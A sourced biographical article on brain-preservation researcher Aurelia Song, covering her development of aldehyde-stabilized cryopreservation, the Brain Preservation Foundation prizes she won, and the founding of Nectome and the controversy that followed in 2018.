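# Aurelia Song, formerly Robert McIntyre: from MIT to 21st Century Medicine and Nectome

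## From MIT to the Brain Preservation Foundation

Aurelia Song is a researcher who works on preserving human brains and bodies after death. She developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a way of storing a whole brain with its fine wiring in place, and won both of the nonprofit Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes with it. She also co-founded the company Nectome to bring preservation to dying people. She published and gave interviews as Robert McIntyre until the early 2020s, and the Foresight Institute's profile *Aurelia Song* gives both names. In *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, she says she aims to make end-of-life preservation "a new global tradition".

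### Cold, fixative and wiring

Cryonics means preserving people at low temperature after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. The physics teacher Robert Ettinger argued for it in a 1964 book, and a Californian group preserved the first person in 1967. Song and Dever write in *Brain Freeze* (2025) that cryonics is attractive because cold slows decay. Every drop of 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions, and liquid nitrogen is cold enough to halve it 22 times, so one second's worth of decay takes 48 days.

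Single cells survive freezing fairly well, but in a whole organ ice crystals tear apart the connections between cells. To prevent this, cryonics teams wash out the blood and pump a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, through the blood vessels (perfusion). At high enough concentrations, the fluid in the tissue sets into a glass instead of crystallizing (vitrification). Nobody has revived a person or any other complex animal after the full procedure.

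Neuroscientists who photograph brain tissue use a different method, because they want a sharp picture and don't need the cells to work again. They first fix the tissue by perfusing the animal with an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, which locks proteins in place within moments. Then they stain a thin piece of the brain with heavy metals, replace its water with resin, cut the hardened block into sections no more than 90 nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Fixation is deadly, and no one knows how to undo it. It also doesn't preserve a brain forever on its own, because the tissue stays wet and molecules in water keep moving. In a talk from about 2018, *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, Song estimated that a fixed brain keeps for several years without much degradation.

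The pictures matter because of the connectome, the complete map of connections between a brain's neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, put the number of connections at 100 trillion in Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* (2016), while Song's talk gives a figure of something like a quadrillion. Many neuroscientists hold that memory and personality lie in the pattern of these connections. If they are right, a brain might keep what matters about a person even after every cell in it has died, provided it is connectomically traceable, meaning that one can follow every synapse back to the neurons it joins.

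### A thesis about a simulated worm

MIT awarded Song a Master of Engineering in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in 2014 for her thesis, *Recognizing actions using embodiment & empathy*, with Patrick Winston as adviser. It addressed action recognition, the problem of working out what a creature is doing from limited data such as a video. Song gave her program a body, a five-segment worm with touch, muscle tension and proprioception (the sense of where one's own parts are), and let it play freely to gather experience of how those senses go together. She then gave the program only proprioception data. Her model, EMPATH, filled in the missing senses from the earlier experience and used the result to recognize actions such as curling and wiggling.

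She ran the worm on CORTEX, a platform she wrote for simulated creatures that can also see and hear. In her thesis abstract, she called it more complete than any other system then available. In the later talk, she said more modestly that the project "worked okay".

She also said there that she had studied under Winston, Gerald Sussman and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. According to the speaker biography for the Long Now Foundation's *Engram Preservation* (2020), she worked with all three on the role of embodiment in AI. MIT's record names only Winston, so the evidence for Minsky's involvement is her own account and a biography that is probably based on it.

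Her accounts seem to differ on when she found the Brain Preservation Foundation. According to her essay with Dever, she learned of it "shortly after graduating from college". According to the talk, she came across its prize while writing her master's thesis, during a year away from MIT. Both can be true if "college" means her first degree, which a master's student would normally have finished. In that case, she found the Foundation by autumn 2014, since the thesis's catalogue entry gives a deposit date of 24 November 2014.

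### Hayworth's challenge to cryonics

Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist behind the Foundation, has a doctorate from the University of Southern California and, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's biography *Kenneth Hayworth*, built several machines for imaging neural circuits at the nanometre scale. He joined Alcor, the largest cryonics organization, and in Ford and Hayworth's interview *Verifiable brain preservation* he recalls asking almost at once what his brain would look like after preservation. The answers disappointed him. Alcor pointed to papers on slices of hippocampus half a millimetre thick. There were also some images of whole brains, but their magnification was too low to show whether the connectome had survived.

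The better images had another problem. Cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain, which shrinks the tissue dramatically. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, explains that it is difficult or impossible to tell whether the connections in such dehydrated tissue are traceable. Hayworth grants that shrinkage doesn't necessarily destroy the connections, but he complained that nobody had shown they survived. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he calls Alcor "small, highly-suspect" and describes the prize as a challenge to it and similar companies.

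Hayworth wrote in a statement included in Fight Aging!'s *The Brain Preservation Technology Prize* that he formed the Foundation with John Smart and Jacob DiMare. Song dates the founding to 2010. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* (2016), probably the better authority, dates it to May 2009 and the launch of the prize to May 2010, after the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, at first an anonymous donor, gave $100,000. Hayworth took the idea of a prize from the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. He hoped to attract neuroscientists as well as cryonicists, because neuroscientists' fixation methods already produced the pictures he wanted, though only in small pieces of tissue. He wrote openly in *Proposal for a Brain Preservation Technology Prize* that the research would offer "a means of avoiding death and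 reaching the distant future".

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) required a team to preserve an entire brain with every synaptic connection intact and traceable, and to make a convincing case that the brain would last more than 100 years in affordable storage. A quarter of the purse was for the first team to do this with a mouse or similar small mammal, using any method that worked in a laboratory. The rest was for preserving the brain of a pig or other large mammal, and a team that did so before anyone had claimed the small-mammal prize would win the whole purse.

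The large-mammal method also had to be suitable for use in a hospital. Surgeons would need a way to check during the operation that fluid was reaching the whole brain, and the procedure had to be one that medical staff might eventually offer for less than $20,000. It could begin "either prior to or shortly after declaration of legal death", a difference Song later spent years working on.

Since nobody could image a whole brain at the necessary resolution, the judges would examine samples. The plan was to slice the brain every millimetre, which gives 5 to 10 faces for a mouse and 30 to 50 for a pig, and to check each face for cracks and voids before photographing parts of it at high magnification. At least three blocks from different places would also be imaged in three dimensions. Each block needed to be only 10 micrometres on a side, but every connection in it had to be traceable in principle.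 Three blocks of that size are a tiny fraction of even a mouse brain, so much of the evidence for preservation had to come from the broader survey of the slices.

To win, a team had to preserve two brains successfully. It could preserve the first unobserved and send in the images, but a Foundation representative would watch the second attempt and take the brain away for independent imaging. The team also had to publish its method in a peer-reviewed journal. The Foundation expected a winner within five years. By 2010, neither cryonics nor chemical fixation had preserved this level of detail across an entire brain.

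### Reviving the animal or reading the wiring

The prize reflected a different view of what counts as evidence from the traditional one in cryonics. Mike Darwin, who became Alcor's president and research director in 1983, had judged procedures by whether they could be reversed. According to Song and Dever, he and his colleague Jerry Leaf washed the blood out of dogs, cooled them to slightly above freezing, and revived them. The dogs could later run around the laboratory. By this test, a protocol is good if as many of its steps as possible are survivable when tried separately.

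A live dog is impressive evidence, and it settles questions that a photograph can't. The Brain Preservation Foundation accepts that if anyone reversibly preserved a whole brain, there would be no question that the technique preserved memory. But Darwin's dogs received no cryoprotectant and never came near the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so the experiment left out the steps most likely to do harm. Darwin and Leaf's own results also gave reason to look more closely. When they delayed perfusion in cats by varying amounts, the brains often looked well preserved under a light microscope, but the electron microscope revealed extensive damage to the synapses after a delay of only 30 minutes.

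Hayworth's alternative, which he called informational integrity, is to run the complete procedure and then examine the structure, regardless of whether the cells could live again. Song explained this to Shermer with the example of a book set in a solid block of epoxy. The book will never open again, but if the epoxy doesn't dissolve the ink, the words are still there, and someone might one day slice the block apart, scan the pages and print a new copy.

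The weak point is the assumption about which parts of the brain hold memory and identity. Reviving a dog shows that everything it needed has survived, including things no one thought to check, while a micrograph can only show that the parts visible in it have survived. The Brain Preservation Foundation acknowledges this in a footnote to its *Prize Overview*, which says it is still unknown exactly which molecular features of synapses and cell nuclei hold memory and identity. Its prize tests the connectome and leaves the rest for possible later prizes. Shermer, who sat on the Foundation's advisory board as its designated devil's advocate, doubted that running a preserved connectome on a computer would be the same as waking up.

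Hayworth answers those who want revival demonstrated first by arguing that people often take precautions before they have proof. He points out in *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* that nobody insists on resurrecting an extinct species before storing DNA from endangered ones. This seems right as an argument for storage, but it doesn't establish that a stored brain contains what revival would need. For that, Hayworth relies on current neuroscientific models of memory.

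Song sided with Hayworth partly because she thinks preservation should be judged by whether the brain's information survives, even if the brain is dead. She also says the lack of any biologically reversible protocol ultimately drew her to this informational standard. Her background in computing may have made the idea feel natural. In the talk she described a project in which enthusiasts photographed the circuits of a dead 6502, an early microprocessor, worked out the connections from the images, and simulated the chip well enough to run its old games. She told the audience that a brain is a much larger job of the same kind. That is a big claim, because the engineers who designed the 6502 knew what every transistor did, and nobody yet knows what every synapse does.

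### From volunteer to laboratory researcher

Her first work for the Foundation was maintaining its website, raising money, and making a series of one-minute videos explaining the science. For the videos, she read a good deal about the rival techniques.

Two teams had entered by 2012. Shawn Mikula, working in Winfried Denk's laboratory in Germany, was fixing mouse brains and embedding them in plastic. Greg Fahy at 21st Century Medicine, a company in Fontana, California, was vitrifying brains without fixing them. Hayworth remembers that each team was sure it would win the prize. In 2015 both were still struggling because Mikula's chemicals did not penetrate the whole brain and Fahy's method caused shrinkage. Song has said that while trying to explain the competitors' methods, she realized she could win herself by fixing the brain first and then vitrifying it.

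She told Popular Science (*Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain*) that the engineer Eric Drexler had already proposed the combination in a 1986 book and that Fahy had tried it on kidneys in 2010. The Foundation's eligibility rules were no obstacle, because they bar directors, officers, judges and advisers from competing but do not mention volunteers.

Song lacked a laboratory, so she wrote a proposal to 21st Century Medicine. The company knew how to perfuse and vitrify organs, and in 2009 Fahy had published a paper on a rabbit kidney that his team cooled to −135 °C, rewarmed and successfully transplanted. Her proposal fit awkwardly with that work, because her method began with a poison and the company's researchers wanted organs that would work again.

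21st Century Medicine was reluctant at first. In her essay with Dever, Song guesses that this was because the project departed from the company's usual experiments, she was fresh out of college, and she had no neuroscience degree, though she had studied some neuroscience at MIT. She replied that the project was crucial for humanity, that she would do excellent lab work, and "above all" that she would work for cheap, and the company accepted. The prize probably helped too. Song (2026) recalls that it let a young researcher tell a superior that the work was more than a personal project.

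She most likely started around the end of 2014. Popular Science reports that she was working on the technique that year, while the Long Now Foundation says she left MIT in 2015. By her own account, she needed about nine months to get the method working, and Hayworth came to inspect it in September 2015.

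## The preservation method and the two prizes, 2015 to 2018

Song's method starts with fixation, a technique used in neuroscience, and ends with vitrification, a cryobiology technique in which 21st Century Medicine specialises. The company has worked on low-temperature organ storage since 1993. Greg Fahy, its chief scientific officer, pioneered vitrification in the 1980s. Song and Dever call the company "the de facto research arm of Alcor". Alcor says in a statement that Fight Aging! reprinted as *Alcor Position Statement on Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2016) that it has used vitrification since 2001, with solutions that 21st Century Medicine developed.

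### Why cryoprotectant shrinks a brain

Vitrification worked well on thin pieces of brain. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reports that with one solution, slices had 91 to 108% of the potassium-to-sodium ratio of untreated slices. Living cells pump potassium in and sodium out, so the ratio falls when they die.

A brain slice soaks up cryoprotectant through its cut faces, but a whole brain has to take it in through the capillaries. Their walls form the blood-brain barrier, which water seems to cross much more easily than cryoprotectant does. When a concentrated solution flows through, water leaves the tissue by osmosis before enough cryoprotectant can replace it. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the brain shrinks to half its size, which squashes the neurons' branches together. Changing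 how quickly the concentration rises doesn't help much. In the mouse experiments of *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, raising the concentration in gradual steps left two brains at 44.5% of normal mass, and starting at full strength left five brains at 55.7%.

Song said in her talk that there was "no good way to win that game", because cryoprotectant crushes the brain if it enters quickly and has time to poison and dissolve it if it enters slowly. Cooling slows the poisoning but also slows the cryoprotectant's entry. Fixation removes the time limit, because fixed tissue can be left for hours.

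Song recalls in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that the hardest part was getting cryoprotectant past the blood-brain barrier, and that even very long perfusions did not prevent dehydration on their own. The published method therefore includes sodium dodecyl sulphate (SDS), a detergent that opens the barrier. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, say it isn't fully established why fixation helps. They think it probably toughens membranes against dehydration, stabilizes the blood vessels so that fluid keeps flowing, makes cells more permeable to cryoprotectant, or does some combination of these.

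The sources give only a rough idea of how Song and Fahy divided the work. She proposed the project and led the experiments. He was her mentor and the senior author of their paper, and much of the vitrification technique came from his earlier work. According to Alcor, the technology for opening the blood-brain barrier also existed before the project, so Song may have adapted it rather than invented it. She still had to make the combination work, and she remembers dozens of experiments in which poorly fixed brains came out warped, crumpled or full of ice.

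### The procedure

Song and Fahy published *Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015. Their procedure starts with a living animal under anaesthetic. In a rabbit, the surgeon puts tubes into both carotid arteries, and a pump sends in a washout solution that replaces the blood and cools the brain. Song says that up to this point a surgical team could in theory put the blood back and save the animal. The next fluid contains 3% glutaraldehyde, which kills the animal.

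The glutaraldehyde stops almost all normal decay within a few minutes. A living brain is about as soft as porridge, but fixation makes it more like soft rubber. After an hour of this perfusion, the brain could sit at room temperature for days without significant change. The pump keeps the fixative circulating while the researchers gradually add ethylene glycol, an ingredient of car antifreeze. Hayworth told Ford that this takes four hours at room temperature and ends at a concentration of 65% weight per volume.

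At 65% ethylene glycol, the fluid contains more antifreeze than water. With weaker solutions, a quickly cooled brain can seem free of ice but still contain tiny seed crystals that grow as the brain warms. At 65%, Song explained, even a crystal dropped into the solution would dissolve, so it doesn't matter how slowly the brain cools or warms.

The brain then goes into a freezer at about −135 °C, where it hardens into a glass. To see how well it has survived, the researchers warm it and remove the cryoprotectant, either by perfusing the whole brain or by letting it diffuse out of slices about 200 micrometres thick. They then prepare the slices for the electron microscope in the usual way. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, the brains looked almost identical to ones that had only been fixed, apart from some minor fixation artefacts. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic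 Self*, adds that the 2015 paper included a temperature-cycling test, which imitates the warming and cooling a brain might go through in decades of storage.

Song had worked out the method on rabbits. Adapting it to pigs took her a single day, and it worked on the first attempt.

### Hayworth's inspection

The prize required more than a journal article, so Hayworth flew to California in September 2015. Song remembers a three-day session, from dawn to dark, in which she preserved, vitrified, rewarmed and processed a rabbit and a pig. When Hayworth wasn't watching the samples, he secured them with tamper-proof stickers. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, he and Shermer watched the rabbit's surgery on 25 September, including the perfusion of glutaraldehyde into the live animal's carotid arteries. Hayworth filmed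 the brain going into the freezer and coming out solid the next day.

The case that a brain will last a century rests on physics, because molecules in a glass at −135 °C barely move. One night in a freezer can't show it directly. The argument is strong, but it assumes that somebody keeps the freezer running. Fixation gives some protection if the freezer fails, since a few days of warmth shouldn't seriously degrade a fixed brain.

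Hayworth cut and imaged the samples at Janelia, the research campus where he works. The Brain Preservation Foundation says the in-depth evaluation of the rabbit brain took four months and covered hundreds of regions in two dimensions. He also imaged three widely separated places in three dimensions, two in the cortex and one in the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. For these he used a microscope that repeatedly shaves a few nanometres off the tissue with an ion beam and photographs the fresh surface. A viewer can follow a nerve fibre from one image to the next. Hayworth scanned the prize entries at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres, much finer than the width of a synapse, which is typically about 100 nanometres.

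Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who studies connectomes, joined Hayworth on the judging panel. They traced neurons through the stacks and agreed that the entries met the standard. Song said in her talk that a single broken synapse would have disqualified the brain. Hayworth thought the mouse brain that Mikula submitted at the same time looked very good, but damage to some large bundles of nerve fibres in the middle ruled it out.

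The record for the pig is a little less complete. Song says she preserved it under Hayworth's supervision. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes Hayworth watching the solid brain being removed from storage, warmed and dissected, but does not mention him watching the perfusion. If he did not watch the perfusion, the judges had to rely on the company's account of how the animal was treated before storage, though they could still assess the condition of the tissue themselves.

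Hayworth saw no ice damage in the pig brain. He took sections from four blocks of tissue and imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen place in each of four sections. Several other regions he imaged gave similar results. The synapses looked as well preserved as those in other glutaraldehyde-perfused brains that neuroscientists use for connectomics, and the nerve fibres appeared traceable. The worst flaws were "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of lipid inside cells, which did not seem to interfere much with tracing.

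The four sharpest volumes the Foundation released for the pig total about 22,000 cubic micrometres, equivalent to a cube 28 micrometres on a side. Nobody has imaged a whole brain at this resolution, so Song is extrapolating from samples when she writes that the method keeps "every synapse intact". This is reasonable, because failed perfusion tends to ruin whole patches of tissue, and a spread of samples has a fair chance of including one.

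The Foundation also had some stake in the result, because it had helped to fund the experiments and Song had once volunteered for it. But it published the images and the original three-dimensional data, so any neuroscientist can look for damage the judges missed. It would be better still if more laboratories repeated the work. As recently as August 2026, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues wrote in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that methods for storing whole fixed brains in this way "have not been widely characterized".

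### The two awards

The Foundation announced the small-mammal prize on 9 February 2016, according to *Implications of the BPF small mammal brain preservation prize* (Wiley, 2016). It awarded 21st Century Medicine $26,735, a quarter of a purse that had grown to $106,940. The winning brain came from a rabbit. Some encyclopedia articles say it came from a mouse, but the mouse brain was Mikula's losing entry.

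The large-mammal prize followed on 13 March 2018, according to Wiley in *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*. In *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the Brain Preservation Foundation names 21st Century Medicine, Song (lead researcher) and Fahy (senior author) as the winners and promises $80,000 to "the researchers". By then, Song had left 21st Century Medicine and co-founded Nectome.

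The rules had asked for a large-mammal method that hospitals might one day use, but the Foundation said in the announcement that it did not support offering this or any other preservation method to patients. It said one laboratory success could not establish the quality control that patients would need. The animals had also been preserved under ideal conditions. Their hearts were still beating when the pump took over, so their brains never went without oxygen. Song and Dever note that doing this to a dying person would be illegal almost everywhere, which is why Song later worked on preservation after death. In 2024, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated the same quality of preservation in a human brain with this method.

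### Can anyone undo fixation?

Alcor called the result "groundbreaking" but had little interest in using the method. It argued that glutaraldehyde causes extreme chemical changes, and that reviving a fixed brain would probably be much harder than reviving one that had only been vitrified. It also warned that fixation makes freezing damage worse wherever too little cryoprotectant gets in, a serious risk under the poor conditions common in cryonics. For anyone working towards reversible preservation, Alcor considered fixation "a research dead end".

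The Foundation agrees that the method kills. Its 2018 announcement describes the result as "a very, very dead brain" and calls biological revival impossible. Wiley, a fellow of the Foundation, had written in 2016 that there was "no conceivable means" of reversing any cryogenic process in mammals. Brian Wowk, a cryobiologist who has published with Fahy, objected in a comment on Wiley's essay, pointing out that when Drexler proposed combining fixation and vitrification in 1986, he also outlined how molecular machines might repair and revive the brain. Wiley replied that any such description was still only initial theory. Wowk is right that people have conceived of a way to reverse fixation, but nobody can do it now, and Drexler's outline doesn't establish whether anyone ever will.

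How much this matters depends on the kind of revival a person hopes for. Hayworth has in mind uploading, in which a machine would destroy the brain while scanning it and a computer would then run the person's mind. He calls the method "cryonics for uploaders", and for this purpose the cells never need to live again. People who think an upload would be only a copy want their original tissue repaired, and for them the crosslinked proteins are an additional problem. The writer at Fight Aging! shares that view of copies but isn't sure the problem is large. Repairing any cryopreserved brain would already take extraordinary control over its chemistry, and people with that ability might not find the crosslinks especially difficult.

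Alcor also complained that the prize favoured methods that produce clear images. It argued that dehydration may hide an intact connectome, and Hayworth agrees that it may. McKenzie and colleagues similarly argue that tissue in which bubble-like spaces have compressed the neurons can fail a test under the electron microscope and still contain the information. These are fair criticisms of treating a failed entry as a destroyed brain, but they don't give a customer much reason to trust a method whose results no one can inspect.

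Fahy kept looking for a way to avoid fixation. In 2026, his team reported in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* that vitrification alone could preserve the fine structure of whole rabbit brains. The evidence for humans is weaker. The commentary *honey i shrunk the brain* points out that the team examined its rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connectome is traceable.

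### What the prize did not test

The judges tested only whether the connectome was preserved, as Hayworth told Ford. They did not check whether memories had survived, and no one knew how to.

Hayworth thinks that much more than the wiring survives. Researchers can still use antibodies to locate particular proteins, including receptors and ion channels, at the synapses of glutaraldehyde-fixed brains. McKenzie and colleagues agree that fixation keeps most proteins in place, but note that it can change their shapes, and that replacing the blood with other fluids probably disturbs the distribution of small molecules.

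Hayworth argues that the wiring might be enough anyway, because a future emulator could estimate the strength of each synapse from its size and fill in the ion channels from what is known about each type of neuron. He thinks small errors shouldn't matter much, since the brain's networks tolerate noise and damage. He told Ford there was a 99% chance that this kind of preservation keeps enough to make revival possible, if anyone in the future wants to attempt it.

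The prize evaluation alone can't support that figure. McKenzie and colleagues say that uncertainty about how the brain stores memories will remain at least until someone can reliably decode them from a static brain. In the interview, Hayworth said he was trying to arrange, with Song, a study of the molecules that survive the procedure, but that funding was one obstacle.

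## Founding Nectome and the dispute of 2018

### A mentor's death

One of Song's academic mentors died in 2016, a few weeks before she won the small-mammal prize. Song and Dever tell the story without naming him. Song had joined Alcor in her twenties and knew it had awarded him a free preservation. When she heard the news two hours after his death, she asked whether anyone had told Alcor, but nobody had thought to. She contacted Alcor at once, but it took several days to recover the body and then froze it without cryoprotectant.

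Around that time, she was working with a human brain that had been immersed in fixative after a similar delay. She wanted to know how her mentor's brain might look, so she took samples from the outermost tissue, which she expected to be in the best condition. Through a light microscope, she could see all the cells and nerve bundles, with no obvious damage, but the electron microscope showed ruined synapses and tissue full of holes. She decided that "anything" was not better than nothing, took off her Alcor bracelet, and soon afterwards cancelled her membership.

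A single brain is weak evidence about how fast human synapses decay, especially when the fixative had to soak in from outside. But the result fitted what Darwin and Leaf had seen in cats. Her mentor had also spent his last week in a coma, with no blood reaching one hemisphere, so even a prompt call to Alcor would have come too late for much of his brain.

Song now had a method that worked on anaesthetized animals and a strong reason to think ordinary cryonics failed people. Adapting the method to people would take surgical practice, work on cadavers and more animal experiments, and she started a company to pay for this work. 21st Century Medicine was an unlikely place for such a project. Biopolitical Times' *What if we told you we could back up your mind?* quotes a press release in which the firm insisted it was "not a cryonics company".

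### McCanna, the grant and Y Combinator

She founded Nectome with Michael McCanna, her former roommate at MIT. They had met as second-year students, taken electrical engineering courses together, and argued late into the night about information theory and neuroscience. McCanna then worked on Amazon's Alexa, at several start-ups and at Dropbox. *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption* (Begley, 2019), a profile for the health news site STAT, dates the company to 2015, but 2016 is more likely, since Song places the decision to found it after her mentor's death. The name Nectome comes from "connectome".

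The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) gave Nectome its first large sum, a small-business research grant for an imaging project with Song as principal investigator. Inknowvation's *Whole Brain Nanoscale Preservation/Imaging* lists $413,765 for 2016 and $502,070 for 2017, or $915,835 in all. Neuroscientists had two promising ways to prepare tissue for nanoscale imaging, but both relied on chemicals soaking in, which limited them to pieces 150 micrometres thick. Nectome proposed to pump the chemicals through the blood vessels instead, so that they would reach the whole brain.

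One of the two techniques was expansion microscopy, which Ed Boyden's group at the MIT Media Lab had invented. It swells tissue to 10 or 20 times its original size, so an ordinary light microscope can show very fine detail. About a third of the grant money went to Boyden's laboratory. Both papers that Grantome lists under the grant are about expansion microscopy.

In the grant abstract, Nectome foresaw a "commercial opportunity in offering brain preservation and processing", as a service for whole brains and as a kit for other laboratories. The abstract didn't mention preserving people in the hope of reviving them.

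Y Combinator (2026), a start-up accelerator, lists Nectome in its winter 2018 batch. It gave each company it accepted $120,000 and three months of coaching, then a chance to pitch to investors. Including that $120,000, Nectome had raised about $1 million, not counting the federal grant.

### A letter and a trial run

In January 2018, Hayworth signed *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation* (Hayworth, 2018), which backed research on the method. He also wanted doctors to develop it into a form of assisted suicide for terminally ill people. He thought it would be "profoundly unethical and immoral" to withhold it from them, and said he would probably choose it himself.

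But he attached conditions. Once a brain had reached its storage temperature, staff should rewarm it, scan all of it for regions the chemicals had missed, and examine needle biopsies from several areas under an electron microscope. The patient's family and the hospital should see the results. Developers should test the full procedure on animals or donated bodies and publish the results before anyone offered it to patients. Patients would also have to understand that the chemicals would kill them and that nobody yet knew how to retrieve the information in a preserved brain.

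Nectome was already preparing to work on donated bodies. In her talk, Song announced a "nanoscale human brain banking project" and said she hoped to receive tissue within 15 to 30 minutes of death, compared with 6 to 20 hours at ordinary brain banks. She, McCanna and a pathologist then spent several weeks in a rented flat in Portland, Oregon, waiting for a body. In February, they obtained the body of an elderly woman. Two and a half hours after her death, they began the six-hour procedure at a mortuary. Song called the brain "one of the best-preserved ever", though she acknowledged the delay had damaged it.

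### "100 percent fatal"

According to Upworthy Science's *The Dangers of Hype*, Nectome launched its website on 1 March 2018. The home page, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Nectome Seeks to Commercialize Aldehyde Stabilized Brain Cryopreservation*, opened with "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" The founders wrote that they aimed to keep all of a brain's memories intact. They believed it would be feasible within the century to digitize this information and "use it to recreate your consciousness".

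On 13 March, the day the Brain Preservation Foundation announced the large-mammal prize, MIT Technology Review published Antonio Regalado's article on Nectome, *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*. Regalado wrote that Nectome planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump in the preserving chemicals while they were alive under general anaesthesia. The company had consulted lawyers about California's End of Life Option Act and believed the plan would be legal. Song told him the product was "100 percent fatal" and that this made Nectome unique among Y Combinator's companies.

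The remark was accurate, since glutaraldehyde kills whoever receives it, but it made a terrible headline. Next to "mind-uploading service", it suggested that Nectome was selling death followed by an upload. The company had no way to upload anyone and proposed only to store brains until somebody else found one. Regalado made clear that the storage service wasn't for sale and might not be for several years. But Nectome had invited the confusion with a home page about backing up minds.

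People could already join a waiting list by paying a refundable $10,000 deposit. Twenty-five had signed up, including Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president. Hayworth wanted Nectome to publish its protocol in a medical journal before offering anything, and he worried that the company could appear to be enticing people to end their lives. He told Regalado that by taking deposits, Song was walking "a very fine line" and may already have crossed it.

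### The critics

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, wrote in 2015 that transhumanists were selling an "abjectly false hope." After looking at Nectome's website, he told MIT Technology Review that it was "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with brain banks. Customers can remove part of that burden by paying for their own storage. Alcor already invests a payment from each member and uses the interest to cover refrigeration. However, funding storage doesn't ensure that people in the future will want to revive strangers.

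Sam Gershman, a Harvard neuroscientist, made the more technical objection that the connections between neurons were almost certainly not enough to reconstruct memories. Researchers had known the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 7,000 synapses, for years and still could not reconstruct the worm's memories from it.

Song had already conceded much of this in her talk. She said that for most of the worm's synapses, nobody knew whether they excited or inhibited the next neuron, and she compared this to a circuit diagram that doesn't label the resistors and capacitors. Like Hayworth, she argued that a fixed brain also keeps its proteins, which future researchers could label. Gershman's example is therefore better evidence against reading memories from wiring alone than against storing brains.

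Jens Foell of Florida State University raised an objection that bears more directly on storage. As Live Science reported, he pointed out that a neuron's firing also depends on proteins inside the cell, some of which are short-lived. If memory depends on something that disappears before the fixative arrives, no later technology can read it from the tissue. Song said in her talk that she found it hard to think of any such mechanism, but she was arguing from what neuroscientists knew at the time and had no experiment to back this up.

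In the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*, Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden called Nectome's basic proposition "just false" and feared that the publicity might lead some people to kill themselves to donate their brains. Sebastian Seung, who had helped to judge the prize, was one of the few neuroscientists to defend the company in public. He granted that reviving memories might be unlikely but said his colleagues couldn't know that it was impossible.

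### The Media Lab's decision

The MIT Media Lab published a statement on 2 April, Quartz reported, describing its link to Nectome as a subcontract under the NIMH grant. Boyden's group was trying to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy to get better pictures of circuits in mouse brains. The lab said that Boyden himself had no financial, operational or contractual tie to the company, and that MIT had told Nectome it intended to end the subcontract because of "the scientific premises underlying the company's commercial plans" and some of Nectome's public statements.

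The Media Lab also said that nobody knows which molecules a brain must keep for its memories to survive, so nobody can say whether any preservation method is good enough. It added that nobody knows whether a person's consciousness can be recreated. Scientists can't measure consciousness directly, and even with a very accurate simulation of a brain, they couldn't tell what it felt, if anything.

The break with MIT was smaller than headlines about the university cutting ties made it sound. MIT was formally a party to the subcontract, but the work belonged to one research group at the Media Lab, and the university had no part in Nectome's commercial plans. The Media Lab called the question of which molecules matter "very interesting" and hoped that MIT would help to answer it. It did not claim that the method had failed. In October, Song gave a talk at the MIT Museum.

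The decision still hurt Nectome, which had lost its best-known scientific collaborator. Song told Live Science that the federal grant was "in transition" and that she couldn't yet say what that meant. Hayworth told Gizmodo that MIT's response was reasonable, because Nectome appeared to be using the relationship to boost its credibility. He also thought the company was "playing by the rules", since it had promised no services to anyone, and advised Song to continue the research in an academic setting.

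### Song's reply

Song began to back away from her earlier plans as soon as the Media Lab published its statement. On 3 April she told Live Science that it would be irresponsible to rush the method into use, and that Nectome had not given embalming fluid to a living animal or person and did not plan to. Her claim about animals can be true only of Nectome, since she had won both prizes by perfusing live animals at 21st Century Medicine. Saying that Nectome did not plan to embalm living people reversed the plan reported three weeks earlier in MIT Technology Review, where she also hoped to try the procedure soon on someone planning an assisted death.

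Nectome also removed the line about backing up minds from its website. The founders had believed it "will be feasible" to digitize a preserved brain, but now wrote that it "could become feasible", and only if a good enough technique really preserved memories. Nectome offered to refund the deposits.

She gave a fuller answer to Begley in January 2019. She said that the supposed waiting list was just 30 "early supporters" of her research, and that nobody had been promised or even offered anything. The company's aim was preserving long-term memory, "not reading or decoding it".

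The claim that nothing was on offer is mostly right, since nobody had bought a preservation and the deposits were refundable. But the people who signed up were reserving a place on a waiting list as well as supporting research. According to Biopolitical Times, Nectome had invited them on its sign-up page to "get on the list" and promised them "first access to services we make available". On the form itself, Nectome warned that the costs weren't final and that the procedure involved heart bypass surgery.

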